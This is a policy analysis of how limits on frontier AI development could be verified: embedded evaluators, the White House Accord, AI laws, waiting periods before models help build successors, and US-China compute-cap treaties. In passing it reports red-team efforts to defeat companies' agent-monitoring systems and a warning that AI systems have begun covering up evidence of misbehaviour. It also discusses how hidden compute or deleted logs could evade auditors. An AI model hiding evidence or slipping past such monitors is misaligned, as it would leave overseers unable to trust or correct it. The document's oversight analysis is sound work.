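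These precautions weaken the commitment. A company that can't discuss a pause with its competitors can't negotiate what they will do in return, and a ban on retaliation removes one of the penalties that could deter cheating. Using an auditor weakens the commitment the least, because each company can still learn through the auditor whether the others have paused.

A government could remove most of the antitrust problem by ordering the pause or granting an exemption, as governments have done in other industries on matters of public importance. According to ABC News, Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is true of measures a company takes alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, but companies that want to agree with each other to pause have much more reason to wait.

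## Evaluators, audits and waiting periods inside AI companies

A company can let outsiders watch its work without any competitor's consent. An evaluator inside the company can also use the code, the logs of who ran which model, and staff who can answer questions, all of which an inspector of foreign data centres lacks. Most checks inside a company require access but no new hardware, and so far each company has largely decided for itself how much access to give.

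### The embedded evaluator

In September 2026, Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step in a three-step plan for pacing AI development. Every frontier company would give an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's, with offices, access badges and company laptops, as ABC News reported. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment in both finished models and the training process. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

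Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators, unlike ordinary outside testers, can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to employees. This access matters most for rules on internal use, because a company can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it to customers, and a tester who receives the model just before release is too late to check that use.

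Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Embedded evaluators resemble these supervisors more in their access than in their authority. American bank examiners act under statute, so a bank cannot refuse them its records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its conduct. An embedded evaluator has only the rights that the company grants and cannot order it to change anything. Anthropic conceded in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

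### What evaluators have done so far

METR's access to Anthropic has grown. For a review in October 2025, METR worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. METR (2026) then said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

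Other companies have admitted outsiders for narrower jobs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Such visits test a company's defences, but they last only a few weeks and do not provide continuing supervision.

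The most thorough assessment so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

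The assessment also showed how much a company's public account can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

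On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

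Anthropic used that right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

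Redaction does less damage to a compliance check than to an estimate of research speed. An evaluator can report in one sentence whether a company broke a waiting period, without revealing anything competitors could copy. But readers need the data behind an estimate of research speed to judge it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The text calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

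1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

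*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, penalties or enforcer, though it mentions that laws might eventually codify the measures. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

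The third layer would be the most useful to an outside verifier, but its wording is weak. An auditor who asks whether controls are "operating as intended" can pass a company whose controls were designed to do very little. The company also chooses the auditor, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the reports to be published. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would therefore learn almost nothing from a successful audit.

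Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated it as an achievement in itself (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is incomplete as an instrument that depends on verification, because a failed check has no consequences unless the company decides to act on it.

### What the law already requires

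State AI laws in the United States rely mainly on disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws that Anthropic supported so that the public could see risks as they emerged. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

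The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

| Instrument | Who checks | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor the company chooses | None | None |
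| California SB 53 | The state, mainly from the company's disclosures | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The state, mainly from the company's disclosures | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

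Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. Khan (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The separate bill on emergency shutdowns would add the penalty that the accord lacks. But a shutdown order is an emergency measure, so its use would still depend on someone detecting the emergency.

None of the four instruments in the table limits how soon a company may use a new model in its own research. Amodei's most recent proposal is meant to fill that gap.

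### Amodei's outline for legislation

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the United States regulate frontier AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block deployment of a model that failed.

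In November, Amodei published a broader outline with five principles. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model each time it starts training one or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
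3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access.
4. A company waits for a fixed period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A model that crosses a capability threshold cannot go into training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

The important change since June is that the November version extends to training and internal use. Under the June proposal, a company that kept a dangerous model for its own research might never have faced a government decision. The November version also depends far more on embedded evaluators, because a regulator that hears only about releases cannot tell when internal use begins.

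The fifth principle would be the hardest to apply, as METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress shows. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. If a law set a threshold at double the earlier rate, the analyst's choice of method could decide whether the company had crossed it. A waiting period at least has a fixed length, although someone must still decide which models are capable enough to trigger it.

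### Two waiting periods and a delayed training run

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days initially, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. It targets what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, so banning all AI assistance would be impractical. The waiting period sets a limit by date instead of by task.

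Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue during the wait. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop the wait without breaking a promise.

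Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The company said it would use the time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. It also said that no incident had caused the delay and that it might extend the delay.

An evaluator could check this delay fairly easily. Pretraining a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, so scheduling records and power use would show an early start. But the company can continue the smaller experiments that prepare for a large run. If those experiments make the run more efficient, a six-week delay may slow progress by less than six weeks.

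### How an evaluator could check a waiting period

In the autumn, METR reviewed training compute and usage data to estimate the overall speed of research. The same data would help verify a waiting period, but evaluators would have to track one model through the company day by day.

Evaluators would first establish the model's identity and the date the waiting period began. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and one saved a week before the end may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Anthropic's wording starts the 14-day wait "after training", so a literal reading would allow researchers to use a late checkpoint before training ends. The company could close that loophole by giving evaluators a hash of every checkpoint as it saves it and applying the wait to all of them. It would also have to register altered copies, because a search for the original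 hash would miss a copy that researchers had compressed or trained further.

Evaluators would then examine who used the model. During the wait, only approved safety and security staff would be allowed to run it, and the system would record each request with the employee's name and project. By the sampling formula for auditing records, about 3,000 random checks would probably catch forbidden research that made up one request in a thousand, assuming evaluators recognise a forbidden request when they read it. Six evaluators could finish these checks in 14 days by each doing about 36 a day.

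They would also need to trust the logs, which the company writes. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and urged companies to treat their monitoring tools as security-critical. If the taps designed for international verification kept a second record, by copying hashes of the traffic to a machine that the company could not alter, evaluators could detect when a request had been deleted from the logs. Anthropic's new restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models should also make checking easier, because those models can run in fewer places.

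Computing time provides a cross-check on the logs. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to produce one. A thousand chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, could therefore produce 200,000 tokens a second, or about 17 billion a day. If the logs account for only 12 billion, the missing 5 billion could support 500 AI research agents, each using 10 million tokens a day. The company might reply that the chips were less efficient than expected, which is common when they run models instead of training them. So this check can expose a large hidden research programme but would probably miss a few agents.

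The hardest judgement is whether a use of the model counts as safety research or capability research. Suppose a safety team asks the new model why an older one ignores certain instructions. The answer may make the older model safer and also make the next one more useful to customers, so a log of the request would not settle which kind of research it was. Anthropic's staffing changes make the distinction harder to enforce. According to Parekh, more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior capability leads, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. Many of the people with permission to use the model will therefore know how to use its answers to build better models.

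A stricter rule could require all code, data and experimental results that the model produces during the waiting period to go into a store that capability teams cannot open until the period ends. This would avoid having to judge why someone made each request. Evaluators could check the store's permissions and compare its contents with later changes to the training code. Urgent safety fixes would need an exception, so purpose would still have to be judged in a smaller number of cases.

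The clearest proof of a breach would be a request from a capability team, an unapproved server holding the model's weights, or training code that matched the model's output during the wait. An employee might also report a breach. But a researcher could read a good idea and use it before the wait ended without copying a file, and no log would record that. Evaluators would have to trust staff not to act on what they remembered.

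Auditors could also discover a breach too late to stop the company from benefiting. A three-week audit cannot stop a breach of a two-week waiting period, though it could lead to a longer wait for the next model. When the waiting period is short, automatic blocks on access are therefore more useful than a careful audit afterwards.

### Whether 14 days is enough

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and adds that six may be an overestimate. Six waits would add up to 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a reason to share that worry. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as implying, on a naive extrapolation, that full recursive self-improvement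 may be less than a year away.

Even 84 days overstates the delay, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that research stops during each wait. In reality, researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research k times as fast, a wait of T days delays progress by T × (1 − 1/k) days. With a 20% speed-up, a 14-day wait delays progress by only 2.3 days, and six waits delay it by 14 days in total. If each new model doubled the speed of research, six waits would delay progress by 42 days.

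The proposed legal wait would do more. A 90-day wait would delay each model by 15 days if AI speeds up research by 20%, and by 45 days if AI doubles its speed. The wait therefore has the most effect when AI contributes most to research, which is a strength of the design.

Amodei defends the 14-day wait as a "first small step" and says a longer wait should bind every frontier company. Anthropic's lead is small, and Parekh reports Amodei's view that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that delayed for long could lose its position. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. That argument should persuade anyone who shares Häggström's estimate of the danger, but Amodei does not share it and believes that careful developers can make the risks very small.

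Häggström has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether 14 days gives Anthropic time to learn much about a new model. METR's autumn assessment took 78 days. It covered much more than a single model, and evaluators can run a standard set of tests faster, but an investigation of that depth would not fit into two weeks, though it would just fit into 90 days.

The short wait is still useful as a trial of the checks. Cheating on it gains a company little, so a modest chance of detection should deter one that values its reputation. A 90-day wait would make cheating about six times as rewarding for the same model. In the repeated game, the required chance of detection would rise by the same factor, all else equal, for example from 5% to 32%. Companies would benefit from finding the gaps in their logs before any move to a longer wait.

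### Evaluators that the company chooses and pays

Anthropic named Accenture, the consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agreed that pooled or government funding would be better but said neither existed yet.

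A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for evaluators, who should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with the last criterion, because it builds part of its consulting business on Claude and so has reason to avoid a finding that would delay the next Claude model.

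METR is in a stronger position. It took no payment for the autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It has also criticised Anthropic in public, including over the February risk report. Such criticism is better evidence of independence than any statement of principles, but none of it stopped a training run or a release. Evaluators will face much greater pressure if an unfavourable report can set a company's work back by months, as it could under Amodei's outline.

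METR also depends on Anthropic for access, as would any future evaluator the company selects. A regulator could assign evaluators from an approved pool, pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, and bar companies from dismissing them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. With repeatable tests, a second evaluator could check the first one's work, so a company would gain less from picking a friendly evaluator.

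### Rules drafted by the companies they bind

Both leading American developers have proposed legislation that would govern them. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the week Altman was meeting congressional leaders, as Khan recounts. It recommended "reverse federalism", in which federal law adopts rules that states have already passed or are considering. Anthropic released its legislative proposal with Amodei's June essay and promised substantial financial backing. Under the White House Accord, the companies will also meet to set standards together.

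Amodei's outline exempts companies far from the frontier, which partly addresses the usual worry that established companies will choose rules they already meet and new competitors cannot afford. It would also make federal law a minimum and let states go further, whereas an industry trying to escape regulation would normally prefer a federal law that overrode the states. Blocking powers and a 90-day wait would be expensive for Anthropic too.

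A waiting period that applies only to models significantly more capable than existing ones slows the leader and may let a follower catch up. That makes it an odd choice for an incumbent seeking protection, but it could also narrow the gap between companies, and in the race models, closely matched competitors sometimes cut safety the most. To prevent this, the wait would also have to cover a follower's best model. The companies have an obvious interest in how a law defines "frontier" and "significantly greater", and they have much of the technical knowledge needed to write those definitions. Embedded evaluators who reported to a regulator could give lawmakers another source of that knowledge.

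## Verified limits between rival states

Waiting periods and embedded evaluators inside American companies would not slow a Chinese developer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If only those two countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A lasting limit therefore has to bind both countries first and others soon afterwards.

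### Five levels of agreement

The table orders possible agreements by how much a state could gain from an undetected breach. In the repeated game, a larger gain requires more reliable checks.

| Agreement | What a verifier must check | What a state must reveal | Gain from a hidden breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a narrow dangerous use | Whether a particular system uses AI for the banned task | Secret military systems, unless the parties accept each other's word | Often small |
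| Shared testing before release | The scores, and that the tested model is the released one | How capable its models are | An earlier release |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | When a new model starts to work on its successor | Records of internal research | Weeks of progress per model |
| Cap on training compute | Where the chips are, and whether they ran a large training job | Its stock of chips and what they ran | A model its rival may not build |
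| Halt | All chips, and the work of AI researchers | Nearly everything about its AI industry | A lead that grows while its rival stands still |

A ban on a narrow use can survive with almost no verification if neither side wants to break it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. An inspector could confirm compliance only by examining nuclear command systems, which neither country would allow. But neither has much reason to let a machine make the decision, so the agreement can rely on trust. A ban on AI-assisted cyberattacks would be much weaker if it also relied on trust, because both sides can profit from such attacks and the victim often can't prove who was responsible.

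Shared testing in a neutral data centre could protect both the model weights and the test questions. Because a rival could use the scores to judge how far ahead or behind it is, the parties might report only a pass or a fail. A state can already test any model whose weights a rival has published, so an agreement would add most for models that stay on the developer's own servers. It would still miss a model that the developer never releases and uses only for research.

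A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would cover that internal use. Suppose both states adopt a 90-day wait before a new model may help build the next one. If AI doubles the speed of research, a developer that secretly skips the wait gains 45 days. Moderately reliable checks could deter that, but the evidence is in request logs and research code, which neither government will want the other's staff to read. The states would need evaluators they both trust, or sealed equipment that reports only whether the developer waited. A speed limit can therefore work with less reliable checks than a compute cap, but those checks require access to more of a company's secrets.

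To verify a compute cap, inspectors have to account for chips and large jobs, but they don't have to judge anyone's research. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder version, in which the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Satellites could do much of the checking. However, a limit on new data centres would not restrict the chips already running or more efficient replacements for them.

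A halt to AI development needs the most verification because any hidden progress breaks it. Researchers can make models more capable by improving algorithms, without using more chips, so verifiers would have to watch people as well as data centres.

### Where Amodei draws the line

Amodei's September 2026 plan starts with embedded evaluators, moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He warns that some steps may be much harder than others and that governments must take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

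In November, Amodei supported slowing AI development but rejected a pause. Amodei argued that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and that companies should accept limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. Amodei gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and developers can build it safely.

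Only the first reason depends on verification. If inspectors could confirm that Chinese developers had stopped too, an American pause would not give them the lead. Better evidence about China would not affect the other two reasons, which are objections to pausing at all. Amodei does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

By this reasoning, the first three levels are worth attempting but a halt is not. Compute caps could be worth attempting or not, depending on how high they are set. A cap well above current training runs would only slow later growth, whereas one below them would stop developers from training new frontier models.

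### Four drafts of a compute limit

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that give figures for such a cap. The strictest is the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The others are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), and a scheme by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues that sets computing budgets for individual chips. The table converts processing speeds into H100s, counting each as 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

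| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | *Keep the Future Human* | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Approval or licence needed above | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Limit on processing speed | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Ban above 10,000 H100s, licence above 100 | Ban above 100,000 H100s, licence above 1,000 | No figure |
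| Existing chips | Owners move clusters above 16 H100s into declared sites | A register, and a search for hidden sites | A register, but no search | Neither a register nor a search |
| New production | Tracking from the factory, possible caps | No tracking at the factory | Tracking from the factory | Tracking and caps |
| Inspection | Resident inspectors and short-notice visits | Inspectors, but no short-notice visits | Reports from the hardware, cryptographic proof of training | Inspectors, cameras and short-notice visits |
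| Institution | A US-Chinese council and a technical body | An authority that approves training runs | An agency modelled on the IAEA | An authority that renews the chips' budgets |

The highest proposed cap on training compute is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues deliberately set theirs below the compute used to train existing models, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their limit. Their draft would nearly halt frontier development, although it lets people keep using existing models.

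Limits on processing speed can matter more than the cap on total training compute. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would restrict most developers long before the training cap did. Under *Keep the Future Human*, 100,000 H100s could reach the same cap in 116 days.

Two of the drafts have no measures for finding hidden chips, so a state could use undeclared chips until someone found them by chance. *Keep the Future Human* avoids the political difficulty of foreign inspectors by having the hardware report its use directly to the international agency, but this requires secure chips that do not yet exist. The agency could also lower the cap as algorithms improved, but each reduction would make the next violation easier to hide, for the reasons Koopmanschap and Barten give.

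### How the strictest draft would work

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Each state would also give the treaty's technical body a register of these chips, update it every 90 days, and announce transfers at least 14 days ahead. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged version, in which states declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that a slower start would give states more time to hide chips.

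Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, including those in China's growing domestic supply chain, and any production they could not track would stop. Members could trade chips fairly freely, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the governing council's consent, because a state could join the treaty, build factories and then leave.

Developers could still train models between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under close supervision. They would have to disclose all their training code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors could read the data but not take it away. Even that access would be a lot to ask of rivals in a close race. At sites that matter for national security, the treaty would allow less physical access and more automated checks. The checks would therefore be weakest at sites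 such as military data centres, where a forbidden run would be easier to hide and rivals would be most suspicious.

The limit of 16 H100s does not affect small users. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But a hundred such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in a week. The proposed treaty would therefore ban stockpiles that owners rotate or network to evade monitoring, along with research into training methods that would work outside monitored sites.

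The wider ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that the transformer architecture behind modern language models cut it by a factor of 7.2. They would ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, as well as work on better AI chips. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so verifiers would interview them, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Such monitoring could be used for repression, but Scher and colleagues accept that danger because they consider it smaller than the danger of an uncontrolled race.

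One of the treaty's assumptions has become weaker. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They added that once developers have AI that can automate much of AI research, an agreement must control its use too, with more invasive checks. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 suggests that this point is near or has already been reached. Under a 2027 version of the treaty, inspectors would have to check what models were doing in data centres, which is much harder than establishing that nobody was training a large new one.

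A council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would approve short-notice inspections, and its proactive decisions would require consensus, so without an exception for inspections, either country could block a visit to its own suspected site. Giving both powers a veto may be the only way to get them to join, but the treaty would then depend on each country's intelligence services to expose the other's violations. In an emergency, the technical body's director could act alone to change the computing thresholds, but only for 30 days.

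### Whether a limit fixes China in second place

Salib and Goldstein, writing in October 2026, predict that China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A May column in Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, offers some slight evidence for this. Its author told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to develop nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One second-hand remark does not establish Beijing's position, but a weaker rival has reason to worry that arms control will preserve the stronger side's advantage.

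American proposals give China grounds for that worry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The company has also suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI, but with few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September, Amodei described coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, accept that their treaty would give up that lead.

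Applying the same rule to both countries can preserve the gap between them or close it. Suppose China is six months behind and each 90-day wait sets a developer back 45 days.

- If the wait applies only to models that advance the world frontier, four waits cost the leader 180 days and erase its lead.
- If it applies to each country's best model, the six-month gap remains.
- A ceiling on training runs lets the follower catch up in scale, because the leader cannot go beyond the ceiling.
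- A freeze on new data centres preserves whatever difference in computing power existed when it began.

The United States would presumably prefer the second or fourth design, and China the first or third. A freeze that gave way to a common ceiling on a fixed date might suit both, since the United States would keep its lead for a time and China would know when it could catch up. The later the date, the more China would see the deal as keeping it permanently in second place.

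### Threatening the chip supply

Salib and Goldstein conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten China's chip supply to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat works by making refusal less attractive. Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 10 and the deal at 7, and a cutoff would lower the value of the race by 1.5 for each year it took Chinese factories to replace the missing chips. The deal becomes the better choice only if replacement takes more than two years. If it takes 18 months, the race is still worth 7.75, so China refuses the deal.

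Better terms can make up for a weaker threat. If the deal let China reach parity and was therefore worth 8, the same 18-month cutoff would be enough. Threats alone would have to be much harsher and would give China more reason to build its own supply.

China's drive for a domestic chip supply chain began long before the United States restricted AI chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Critics of export controls argue that pressure speeds up Chinese production, which would weaken the threat of controls over time. But the drive continued even when Washington loosened its controls. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia and other companies to sell high-end chips to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, and Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit some of those purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025).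 In the same month, Ruwitch (*In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own*, 2025) found China's chip industry hurrying to escape Western controls. Since Beijing pursued its own chips while American supply was increasing, a new threat would probably make that effort more urgent without changing its direction.

The threat may also have limited effect, because a government that leaves hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong may not greatly fear losing access to them. Chinese companies seem to want advanced chips more than their government does. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Parekh cites a Wall Street Journal report that data centres in Malaysia have become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

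A

 supply of 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.5 million H100s, at 1,000 per megawatt. Running at 40% efficiency for 100 days, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the highest cap in the four drafts. So a cutoff would slow China's future growth but leave enough chips for a frontier programme if China could gather them into large clusters.

A threat also has to be conditional. Beijing gains nothing by agreeing to a deal if Washington intends to cut off supply anyway, and the November rule on remote access already targets the Malaysian route regardless of what China does about AI safety. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on the transactional approach, at least for chips. Amodei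 would keep the export controls in place while coordinating, which leaves Washington less to offer Beijing.

The December 2025 decision was an unpromising start to such bargaining. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return for the chips. Chip supply is still useful leverage, but it will weaken as Chinese production grows. It is more likely to work as part of an offer that lets China catch up.

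### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in 2026. Before they met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponization and runaway AI as the two risks that needed their attention, according to a Townhall column. Before their second meeting, in Washington in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was more doubtful that the two leaders would slow AI down, though it advised readers not to rule it out.

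The doubts were justified. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the three-day summit produced no major breakthroughs. It did produce three agreements that bear on AI or on military crises:

| Agreement | What it provides | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | A way to communicate about AI-related incidents and discuss risks and benefits | None announced |
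| AI dialogue | Talks scheduled for November | None announced |
| Military memorandum | A promise to sign an understanding on crisis communication and prevention | None announced |

None of these restricts how either country develops AI. The incident channel could still help a later agreement, because a state that detects a strange attack or a sudden surge in computing could ask the other government about it before assuming a breach. But the announced terms provide no way to check the other government's answer. Amodei welcomed the channel in November as a step towards further cooperation.

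The official position that China's Foreign Ministry stated after the summit is mostly about communication. Wu describes the ministry's account as a single page with few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries last. That aim is more modest than pacing AI, and it doesn't require either side to admit inspectors.

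There are other reasons to doubt that a verified limit is close. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, which gives neither side much confidence in long-term promises. Two months after the summit, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres. The two governments would also have to settle whether China should be allowed to catch up, a question they can avoid when discussing shared risks.

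Domestic opinion may give American leaders more room. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The post also sketches how the two countries might combine several verification methods after a "warning shot", a serious incident that alarms both governments. Waiting for such an incident would be risky because inspectors would have to work with whatever equipment existed at the time.

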